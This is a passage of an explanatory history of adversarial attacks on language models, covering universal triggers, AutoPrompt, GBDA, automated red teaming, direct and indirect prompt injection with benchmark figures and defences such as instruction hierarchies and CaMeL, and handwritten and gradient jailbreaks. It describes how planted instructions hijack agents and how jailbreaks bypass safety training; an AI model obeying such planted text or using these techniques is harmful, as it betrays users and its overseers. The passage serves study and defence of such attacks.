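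The right constraints also depend on the attacker's goal. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but a spammer who puts digits in words only needs the reader to understand the offer. For spammers, the strict constraints exclude many texts that would work, while the original constraints allow some that wouldn't.

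## From wrong labels to steered text, 2019 to 2022

Synonym attacks have to preserve a text's meaning so that its original label stays correct. From 2019, language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs, and a text has no single correct continuation. An attacker of such a model chooses some content, such as an insult or a false claim, and looks for an input that makes the model write it. The input doesn't need to resemble a harmless original, so there is often no perturbation to measure or limit. Success is harder to define than a changed label, because a person or a trained classifier has to read the output and decide whether it is offensive.

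### Universal adversarial triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string of tokens, a *trigger*, that has the same effect in front of any text. It is the textual counterpart of the universal patterns that fool image classifiers. For a model f and a target output y, the attacker wants the trigger a that minimises

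average over all texts t of loss(y, f(a followed by t))

The search works as follows:

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with copies of "the".
2. Put the trigger in front of a batch of texts and compute the gradient at each trigger position, averaged over the batch.
3. Use HotFlip's estimate to rank every word in the vocabulary as a replacement.
4. Go through the positions from left to right, run the model on the most promising replacements (20 per position, for example), and keep the few triggers with the lowest loss.
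5. Repeat with another batch.

Averaging the loss across texts makes the trigger universal. If a swap would lower the loss by 0.5 on one text and raise it by 0.9 on another, the average loss would rise by 0.2, so the search rejects the swap.

Wallace and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by putting the same three unrelated words in front of each one. They excluded words that express an opinion, because those would have made the task trivial.

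In tests of textual entailment, adding one word to the start of the second sentence in each pair cut accuracy from about 90% to under 1% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A negative word made one network label 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. Negative words do change a sentence's meaning, but a word from sport worked about as well. The attack also worked on a network that wasn't used in the search for these words.

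Much of this comes from the training data, where some words occur mainly in sentences with one label, and the networks had learned to rely on those words. When the researchers chose words strongly associated with contradictions, without using the gradient, one network's accuracy on entailment pairs still fell below 4%. These words resemble the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described in images.

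For question answering, the trigger contained the answer the attacker wanted, such as "New York" for every "where" question, surrounded by words found by the search. The table shows how often each network gave exactly that answer. The search used only the first network, BiDAF. Two of the others are versions of BiDAF, one using ELMo word vectors, which depend on the surrounding text, and the other using word vectors built from characters.

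| Question | Number of questions | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 31.6% | 14.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 48.3% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| When | 713 | 44.0% | 20.8% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Where | 478 | 46.7% | 9.4% | 5.9% | 9.4% |

The paper's headline figure for "why" questions is higher, at 72%, but it doesn't measure transfer alone. The researchers deleted words from the trigger while querying the ELMo network and kept the version that fooled it most often.

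Replacing only "New York" with "Los Angeles" raised the success rate on BiDAF to 49.2%. When the researchers cut each question down to its question word, the "who", "when" and "where" triggers worked every time. BiDAF apparently selected any answer of the right type with the right sort of words around it, and made little use of the rest of the question.

In their attack on GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues aimed for a kind of content, since there was no label to change. A good language model continues whatever the user has written, so no trigger could make it produce the same sentence after every input. The researchers wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that made the smallest GPT-2 model likely to produce them. Given the resulting nonsense string as input, the model produced an explicitly racist statement in 63 of 100 samples. One of the tokens named an ethnic group, but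 that word alone had this effect in only 2% of samples. The same string drew racist statements in 58% of samples from a GPT-2 model three times the size. Both models wrote racist text beyond the thirty statements used in the search.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) points out that simple rules can detect such ungrammatical strings. That protection is limited because *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced classifier triggers that looked natural to people.

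### AutoPrompt

The same search has harmless uses. Researchers can test which facts models such as BERT have learned by having them complete sentences like "Obama was born in ___". In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) noted that a model may give the wrong answer with one wording, or *prompt*, and the right answer with another, so any one prompt gives only a lower limit on what the model has learned.

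In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the trigger search to write better prompts. Two members of the team had worked on the triggers. To test whether a model could judge film reviews without further training, they put several trigger tokens and a blank after each review. They then searched for tokens that made the model fill the blank with a suitable word, such as "marvelous" after a favourable review. At each step, the search picks one trigger position, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model with each one and keeps the best.

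| Task | Model | Handwritten prompt | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa, a later version of BERT | 85.2% | 91.4% |
| Facts | BERT | 31.1% | 43.3% |

The best earlier single prompts for facts, from Jiang and colleagues, had reached 34.1%. The new prompts were as odd as the triggers. The best one for RoBERTa was five unrelated words, one of them misspelt.

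Some of the gain may come from the prompts themselves rather than from facts stored in the models. The search used up to 1,000 training facts of each type. Shin and colleagues kept the answers out of the prompts, but found that when some answers were much more common than others, the prompts often just made the most common answer more likely.

AutoPrompt turned the trigger search into a general tool for finding an input that makes a model produce chosen words. The mathematics is the same whether those words name a birthplace or begin an answer the model is supposed to refuse. Shin and colleagues also noted that the method extends easily to models like GPT-3, which write from left to right. Three years later, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked chatbots with what they called "a simple extension of the AutoPrompt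 method".

### GBDA: searching over probabilities

Triggers and AutoPrompt use the gradient only to suggest swaps, then test them by running the model. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) uses ordinary gradient descent instead. Its attack, GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), still flips labels, but the search method could serve other goals.

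GBDA optimizes a table of scores rather than a single altered text. The table has a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities, and drawing one token from each row gives a text. Unlike words, scores can change by tiny amounts. The remaining obstacle is that a random draw has no useful gradient.

The *Gumbel-softmax* gets around this. Suppose that at one position "film" has a score of 2 and "movie" a score of 1, which correspond to probabilities of 73% and 27%. One way to draw a word with these probabilities is to add a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution to each score and take the word with the higher total. If the random numbers are 0.1 for "film" and 1.5 for "movie", the totals are 2.1 and 2.5, so "movie" is chosen.

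GBDA puts the two totals through a softmax instead of taking "movie" outright. At a temperature of 1, this gives 60% "movie" and 40% "film". At 0.1, it gives 98% and 2%, which is close to picking "movie" alone. The network receives a blend of the two word vectors in these proportions. The blend changes smoothly with the scores, so GBDA can use the gradient to adjust them. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had used a related technique against text classifiers.

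GBDA minimises a sum of three terms:

margin loss + λ₁ · (improbability of the text) + λ₂ · (1 − similarity to the original)

The first term is Carlini and Wagner's margin objective. The second, the fluency penalty, uses a language model to measure how unlikely each token is after the ones before it. The third uses BERTScore, which matches each original token with the most similar one in the new text, taking context into account. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. With the fluency penalty, GBDA changed a classifier's label for a story about computer sales from science to business by replacing "Market" with "Index" and "computers" with "consumers". Without the penalty, it filled the story with word fragments.

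The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%. The attacker can also use the finished table to generate as many texts as needed to try on other models. Texts from tables made on GPT-2 cut BERT's accuracy on full-length film reviews to 8.5%, with 116 queries per review and access only to BERT's labels. TextFooler needed about ten times as many queries, as well as the classifier's scores, and was less effective.

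GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, and its similarity penalty doesn't guarantee that the replacements preserve meaning. In one of the paper's examples, "There is no assigned value" becomes "There is varying assigned value", and the network's answer changes from contradiction to entailment. Removing "no" changes what the sentence means, so the new answer may well be right.

GBDA did much worse when researchers tried to make language models write particular text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) found that GBDA and a stronger attack failed on most test cases, and explained that the attacks now had to "control the output at a distance". When Zou and colleagues tested attacks on 100 harmful target strings, AutoPrompt made a chatbot produce 25 of them exactly, and GBDA none.

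### Language models that write the tests

A nonsense string can show that a model can fail, but it gives little evidence of what ordinary users will encounter. To get natural questions, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write them for another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. *Red teaming* means testing a system by attacking it. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The chatbot had a handwritten prompt to guide its behaviour but no safety training. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller model, trained on conversations that people had marked as offensive or not, classified the replies.

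They compared four ways of writing questions:

- **Zero-shot:** Gopher continues a numbered list of questions to ask someone.
- **Few-shot:** the list already contains five of the earlier questions, mostly ones that drew offensive replies. A question whose reply has a 90% chance of being offensive is about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with a 10% chance.
- **Supervised learning:** Gopher trains further on the questions that worked.
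- **Reinforcement learning:** Gopher writes questions, receives a higher reward the more offensive the reply seems to the classifier, and adjusts its parameters to earn more. A penalty for moving too far from its starting point helps to keep the questions varied.

None of these methods needs the target's gradients. Zero-shot sampling produced 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew replies that the classifier labeled offensive. Few-shot and supervised learning raised the rate. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty raised it to over 40%, but 78% of those questions exploited the same weakness by including the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human testers.

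The tests also revealed other problems:

- In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data.
- When 100,000 questions asked for a phone number, 3,206 replies contained one. Some were real, and in one case the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own.
- In longer conversations, an offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely.

Some failures had causes that developers could fix. For example, an offensive joke that the chatbot often told appeared 546 times in its training data.

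The counts of offensive replies depend on the classifier, and reinforcement learning gives the same reward whether the classifier is right or wrong. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), which develops the method further, gives an example of a chatbot explaining that cats can't be friends with humans. The classifier gave this reply a 98.7% probability of being toxic.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), from Anthropic, used people to write attacks instead, and collected 38,961 of them. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types of model tested did not.

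Safety training also made most of these automated methods much less effective. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) adapted them to make chatbots carry out harmful requests. The table gives the methods' success rates against Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained against several rounds of human attacks, and their average success rates across the 19 models on which the researchers ran every method.

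| Method | Average of 19 models | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 44% | 15.3% |
| Few-shot questions | 38% | 4.3% |
| Universal triggers | 31% | 4.5% |
| GBDA | 30% | 1.4% |
| Zero-shot questions | 30% | 2.0% |
| The request itself, unaltered | 29% | 0.8% |

Triggers, GBDA and zero-shot questions did little better on average than asking directly. Only AutoPrompt succeeded more than 5% of the time on Llama 2.

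## Prompt injection, 2022 to 2026

Researchers had needed a gradient search to find the strings of nonsense that made GPT-2 write a chosen kind of text. By 2022, companies were building products on GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model that could follow written instructions, and an attacker could steer those products with a plain English sentence. For example, a developer building a translation service would write "Translate the following text from English to French", paste the customer's text after it and send the result to GPT-3. If the customer's text contained its own instruction, GPT-3 often followed that one instead.

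### How the attack got its name

The earliest known report of prompt injection was private. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company told OpenAI about the vulnerability on 3 May 2022, after finding it in tests where GPT-3 had to classify text.

The attack became public in September 2022, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text containing an instruction to disregard the request and output a joke phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase, even when the request included a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. The same month, Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Preamble, described the same weakness in an academic paper, *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial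 Examples*.

In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Willison also used prompt injection to make GPT-3 print the developer's instructions, which companies often wanted to keep secret. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

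In November 2022, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro named the two kinds of attack and measured their success rates in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. In *goal hijacking*, the attacker makes the model output a phrase they choose instead of doing its task. In *prompt leaking*, the attacker makes it reveal the developer's instructions. Perez and Ribeiro attacked 35 sample applications from OpenAI's website with short handwritten texts. Their main hijacking attack succeeded 58.6% of the time and their best leaking attack 23.6%.

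Small differences in wording greatly changed how often the attacks worked. Three ways of asking for the developer's instructions succeeded 2.9%, 12.1% and 23.6% of the time. Hijacking succeeded more often (70%) when the target phrase was harmless. The most capable version of GPT-3 in the test was the easiest to hijack. The same attack succeeded only 13.8% to 30.5% of the time on four smaller or older versions, probably because an attacker's instructions have little effect on a model that is poor at following instructions.

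### One stream of tokens

A harmless request can show why prompt injection works. Suppose a customer of the translation service wants to translate the sentence "Please write your answer in capital letters." The correct output is "Veuillez écrire votre réponse en majuscules." A model that takes the sentence as an instruction might output "VEUILLEZ ÉCRIRE VOTRE RÉPONSE EN MAJUSCULES." The model receives the developer's request and the customer's sentence as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing forces it to treat the first part as a command and the rest as text to translate. Chat products insert special markers between the developer's text, the user's text and text from other sources. But those markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give to the text that follows each one.

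SQL injection has a similar cause. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. A carelessly written program pastes whatever a visitor types as their name into one of these commands. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it and, for example, delete the list of users.

Programmers can prevent this with a *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database software then handles the name as a value, whatever it contains. This works because SQL has a strict grammar, so software can determine exactly where a value begins and ends. It also works because the database only has to store the name or compare it with other names, without interpreting its meaning.

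A language model has no such grammar to rely on, since almost any sentence can be either an instruction or a text to translate. It also has to process the meaning of the data to do its job, so the data inevitably influences the output. And sometimes the user wants the model to follow instructions that someone else wrote, such as a list of errands in an email. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a recent benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions of this kind, so a defence that ignores every instruction in outside text would fail some of the benchmark's tasks.

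Willison first hoped for an equivalent of parameterised queries, with the instruction and the data as separate inputs. One OpenAI model accepted them separately but was still vulnerable. By April 2023, Willison thought a real equivalent would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the design of language models at the time. Simpler fixes also failed. Goodside suggested putting the customer's text in quotation marks, but another programmer found a text that got around them. Others suggested asking a second model whether an attack had taken place, but the attacker's text can include a message for that model too. Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) of knowing how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks, but not prompt injection.

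The analogy is therefore good for explaining how the attack arises, but misleading if it suggests that a similar cure is available.

### Instructions planted in web pages and emails

In all these cases, the attacker typed the text into the application. This is *direct* prompt injection, and it usually does limited damage because the attacker mostly controls only their own session. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that chatbots were starting to search the web and read email, so an attacker could reach other people's sessions without using the application. They called this *indirect* prompt injection.

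The attacker can put the text on a web page, in the comments of a program that others will download, or in an email to the victim. The text can be invisible to people, since a model receives parts of a web page that a browser doesn't display. An attacker can also trick users into copying the text and pasting it into a chatbot.

The attack does most harm when the model can use tools, such as a search engine or an email account. A model can't operate a tool directly. It writes a *tool call*, a piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in details such as the recipient of an email, and ordinary software carries it out. An indirect attack then goes as follows:

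1. The attacker plants an instruction where the model is likely to come across it.
2. The user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of a web page.
3. The application fetches the page and adds its text to the model's input, after the user's request.
4. The model follows the planted instruction and writes a tool call that the user never asked for.
5. The application carries out the call with the user's permissions. To the software, it looks just like a call that the user wanted.
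6. The result goes back into the model's input. The model may make further calls, then answer the user's question as if nothing had happened.

Greshake and colleagues tested such attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding text in web pages that it read from the browser's sidebar. In one test, the hidden text was an instruction to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion, with no method of persuasion specified. After a query about the weather, the chatbot started asking personal questions, and it later used the name in a link that it urged the user to click. Bing Chat normally ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but not when the same kind of text came from a web page.

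They also built assistants with simulated tools on GPT-4 and other OpenAI models. One read an email containing an injection and forwarded the injection to people in the user's address book, the way a computer worm spreads. Another saved an injection in its long-term memory. After a restart, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation, and then it began to talk like a pirate again.

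These demonstrations showed what could happen, but they don't indicate how often an attack would succeed. The assistants' tools returned content that the researchers had prepared. In a test on GitHub Copilot, a commercial code-completion product, the attack worked but was much less effective in larger programs.

An indirect injection resembles an adversarial patch, the printed sticker that made a network classify an image as a toaster when placed beside a banana. In both cases, the attacker leaves something in the environment without knowing what else the system will be processing when it encounters it. Unlike a patch, which comes from a gradient search, an injection can be an ordinary sentence that anyone could write and understand. Greshake and colleagues stress that the attacker needs little skill, money or knowledge of the model.

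The two attacks also exploit different weaknesses. A patch that makes a classifier call a banana a toaster exploits an error, which developers can hope to remove without losing anything. An injection exploits the model's ability to follow instructions in text, which developers trained deliberately and can't remove. It can trigger any action for which the model has a tool, whereas a patch can only change a classifier's answer.

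### Measuring it: AgentDojo

An *agent* is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test that measures how often injections succeed against agents and how well the agents do their normal work. It simulates four settings, each with its own data and tools.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
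| Slack, a messaging service | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel bookings | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one combination, the user might ask how many appointments they have today, while planted text is meant to make the agent send a security code to a stranger. The planted text appears in places an outsider could realistically control, such as the body of an email.

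After each run, a short program checks the simulated data to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it met the attacker's goal, such as sending the email. Some other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

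The table gives results for some of the ten models in the original paper, all under the same generic attack.

| Model | User tasks solved, no attack | User tasks solved under attack | Attacker's goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
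| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

(The paper's introduction says that attacks succeed less than 25% of the time against the best agents. Its full results, which include models released later, show higher rates.)

Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, as Perez and Ribeiro had found with GPT-3. This is partly because weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when they attempt it. Command R+, for example, looks safe in the table mainly because it could do so little. But capable models aren't always easy to attack. Claude 3 Opus solved almost as many tasks as GPT-4o and met the attacker's goal less than a quarter as often.

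Success also depended heavily on the details of the attack. On GPT-4o, three simple or previously published phrasings succeeded 4% to 6% of the time, while the researchers' own phrasing succeeded 47.7%. (One table gives 57.7%, probably a misprint, since choosing the best of the four phrasings for each case reached only 57.55%.) Addressing both the user and the model by their correct names raised the rate by two percentage points, but getting either name wrong roughly halved it. In the Slack setting, where attackers controlled much of the text the agent read, the rate was 92%. Attackers never achieved one goal in the travel setting, because it required two unrelated actions and the agent often completed only one.

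The researchers then added simple defences to GPT-4o.

| Defence | Attacker's goal met | User tasks solved under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 50% |
| Repeating the user's request after every tool call | 27.8% | 67.3% |
| A classifier that stops the agent when it detects an injection | 8% | 21.1% |
| Choosing the necessary tools before reading any outside text | 7.5% | 56.3% |

The classifier raised so many false alarms that the agent did less than half as much useful work. Choosing the tools in advance was the best compromise. For example, an agent summarising emails gets a tool for reading them but none for sending them, so an injected instruction to send an email has no effect.

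This fails when the user's task and the attacker's goal need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the combinations. It also fails when the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read something. The results in all four rows come from attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. Later tests of injection defences showed that attackers who adapt do much better.

### Training a model to rank instructions

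Developers can also try to train the model to prioritize instructions by who gave them. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), whose first author, Eric Wallace, had earlier worked on universal triggers, compares a language model to an operating system, which gives programs different levels of privilege. Only the most trusted code runs in "kernel mode", where it can do anything the machine allows. Language models of the time in effect ran every instruction in kernel mode, including those from a stranger's web page.

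The proposed remedy ranks the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text from tools last. The researchers generated training examples in which instructions from different levels conflict, and trained GPT-3.5 to follow the higher-ranked one. Suppose the developer tells the model to answer only in English, the user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to answer in French. The model should summarize the page in English.

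This inconveniences the user little, because the model works as before and needs no extra software between it and its tools. But the hierarchy is only a learned tendency, unlike an operating system's privilege checks, which follow fixed rules that a program can't change by phrasing a request differently. The model has to infer in each case whether two instructions conflict and where each came from, and it can be wrong, just as an adversarially trained image classifier still fails on some images. If training makes it too strict, it will also ignore outside instructions that the user wanted it to follow.

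Real products may need more than three levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that no published method had gone beyond three or four, and proposes one with five. Its training method also penalizes overriding a platform's safety rules more heavily than overriding a rule near the bottom of the hierarchy.

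### CaMeL: checks outside the model

CaMeL, a design from 2025, is meant to limit the damage when an injection succeeds. It builds on an idea that Willison published in April 2023, which is to divide the work between a model that can use tools but never receives outside text and a second model that reads the outside text but has no tools.

Take one of AgentDojo's tasks, in which the user wants to invite Dora to Slack and says that her address is on her website. The first model sees only this request and writes a short program:

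1. Fetch the website.
2. Have the second model find the email address on it.
3. Invite that address.

Ordinary software then runs the program. If an attacker has planted text on the website telling the agent to send out the user's files, the text has no effect, because the program has no step for sending files and the second model can't add one.

The attacker can still make the second model return a different address, and the program would then invite the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and checks those labels against a set of rules before each tool call. In this example, the label shows that the address came from a website. A rule could forbid invitations to such addresses, but that would also block the task the user asked for. Asking the user to confirm the address would allow the task but interrupt the user, and users who have to confirm many things may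 stop reading the requests.

CaMeL's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so new phrasings don't weaken it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares it with *sandboxing*, which restricts the resources that a program can use. If a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injection can still make the agent send private data in a plausible email. CaMeL can allow one email and block another, depending on where their contents came from.

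However, someone has to write those rules for every tool, and a task is hard to plan in advance when its steps depend on what the agent reads. An assistant told to "do whatever Anna's email asks" can't write the full program before reading the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of a restricted version of Python for the programs, because some of its features make it hard to guarantee where information will flow. It recommends a simpler, purpose-built language.

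CaMeL also can't protect the content of an answer. When a user asks for a hotel recommendation, text on one hotel's page can make the model recommend that hotel without any forbidden tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues had already raised this objection to earlier designs that isolate the model's tools from outside text.

### Incidents and current rates

In December 2024, according to Wikipedia, *The Guardian* reported that invisible text on a web page could make ChatGPT's search tool assess a product favourably despite negative reviews on the same page. EchoLeak, a more serious flaw from 2025, allowed an outsider to extract information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI01 — Agent Goal Hijack* lists EchoLeak as an injection that arrived by email.

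Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection in *system cards*, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the rate depends heavily on what the agent is doing. As VentureBeat reported, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. The attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

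If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The measured rate was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts, which suggests that some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Still, the success rate for single attempts is a poor guide to safety when an attacker can plant many versions of a text and needs only one to work.

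Later models have improved on at least some tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest injection rate yet on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. But it scored between two earlier Claude models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded GPT-6 Astra. About 0.05% of direct prompt injections succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI had trained to find prompt-injection weaknesses. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% of the time against Luna, two other versions of GPT-5.6.

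These rates are far below GPT-4o's 47.7% on AgentDojo in 2024, but the tests differ, so the gap can't be used to measure progress. They also don't give the probability of a breach in a real product, since they count successful attempts in OpenAI's own test environments. But at a rate of 3.77%, an attacker who plants one text where a thousand agents will read it would take control of about 38 of them.

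## Jailbreaks and the return of gradient search, 2022 to 2023

Jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, became popular soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People wrote the first ones by hand, without gradients or programming. By the summer of 2023, researchers had an explanation for why they worked and a gradient search that could produce jailbreaks automatically.

### Handwritten jailbreaks

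The word "jailbreak" comes from phones, where it means removing the manufacturer's restrictions (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*). Many early jailbreaks used role play, in which the user asked the chatbot to play a character that had no rules. Others used a pretext. Some users told ChatGPT that they were studying the harms of language models and needed examples of what a model should not say (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). Users shared jailbreaks on social media, and one website ranked them by votes. After developers trained their models to resist the known jailbreaks, users wrote new ones.

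In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, which they call *competing objectives*, is that a chatbot learns to refuse certain requests but also to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, and these goals can conflict. Suppose a developer trains a film chatbot never to reveal an ending. A user asks how a film ends and tells the chatbot to start its reply with an enthusiastic yes. The chatbot says yes because that instruction is harmless in itself. In the text it learned from, a refusal rarely follows enthusiastic agreement, so the most plausible continuation is now the ending.

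The second reason is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns language from vast and varied text, but its safety training is much narrower, so it has skills that safety training didn't cover. One is reading Base64, a code for writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The film chatbot may have learned to refuse questions in English but not in Base64, even though it understands both.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design new attacks, and tested 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their 32 harmful requests came from the two companies' safety tests, so the companies had already worked on them. The researchers read every reply and recorded whether the model had complied, refused or done neither. The table shows how often two of the models complied.

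| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Asking for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ruling out the usual phrases of a refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Base64, for both request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Best role play from the website | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination of simple attacks | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

On another 317 requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing the attacks, at least one of the three best attacks worked for 96% of them on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

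"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" also tested whether the attacks worked for the proposed reasons by altering them. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to begin its reply with just "Hello!", the attack's success rate fell from 22% to 6%. When the rules against apologising were reversed to encourage it, the success rate fell from 25% to zero.

Claude scored zero for role play apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. It even refused a harmless request presented as role play. But this training did not protect it against the other attacks, much as Jia and Liang's retrained network had resisted little beyond the attack it was trained on.

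Base64 attacks rarely worked on the smaller GPT-3.5, which usually failed to understand the request. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models will not solve the problem by themselves, since safety training has to cover each new skill a model gains. They argue that safeguards must be as capable as the model they protect, because a filter that can't read Base64, for example, can't block a request written in it.

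This account fits the results well, but the evidence is indirect because the companies had not published the models or their training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a "prominent hypothesis" and describes the reasons for such failures as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for the second part of the account from tests that combined attacks a model can resist individually.

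### Weak attacks or robust models?

Unlike handwritten jailbreaks, gradient attacks don't depend on someone's ingenuity, but in early 2023 they seemed unable to overcome safety training. Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and nine others investigated this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* Their main target was Vicuna, an open chatbot made by training Meta's LLaMA on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna had also learned from those conversations to refuse harmful requests.

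Researchers tried to make chatbots produce short toxic phrases by adding 30 tokens to the user's message. They used GBDA and a stronger attack called ARCA, which resembles AutoPrompt but computes gradients at several possible replacement tokens as well as the current one. With the tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, 61% on a version of LLaMA without safety training and 8% on Vicuna. GBDA succeeded 16%, 10% and 1% of the time, respectively.

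Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were too weak to find its failures. To find out which, the researchers built tests for which they knew a successful input existed. They took a fragment of text, put up to a million different short token sequences in front of it and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next. For example, GPT-2 nearly always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but it may write a closing bracket instead if there is an opening bracket before the name. The researchers picked a rare output like this and tested whether the attacks could find any sequence that produced it.

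ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Because these attacks miss most of the solutions known to exist, their failure against Vicuna can't show that it has none. Papernot and colleagues had made the same mistake with defensive distillation, treating failed attacks as evidence of robustness.

These tests showed only that the attacks were weak, since GPT-2 had no safety training and the target outputs were harmless. Evidence about Vicuna itself came from images. Some chatbots also accept pictures, which an image network converts into vectors of the kind that the language model normally receives for tokens. Every step from pixel to output is smooth, so the attacker can use PGD to raise the probability of a chosen phrase. Starting from random noise, with no limit on the change and at most 500 steps, PGD succeeded every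 time on all four models tested. (The paper describes one of them, LLaVA, as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the average changes it reports differ by a factor of three to five.)

One of the four, MiniGPT-4, contains an unmodified copy of Vicuna. Vicuna had resisted nearly all the text attacks, but it produced any toxic phrase the researchers chose once they could attack it through images. The lack of small steps between words had protected it, much as gradient masking protects an image classifier, and its safety training had not made it robust. But a picture can produce vectors that don't correspond to any text, so Carlini and colleagues could only conjecture that a better search would find text that worked as well.

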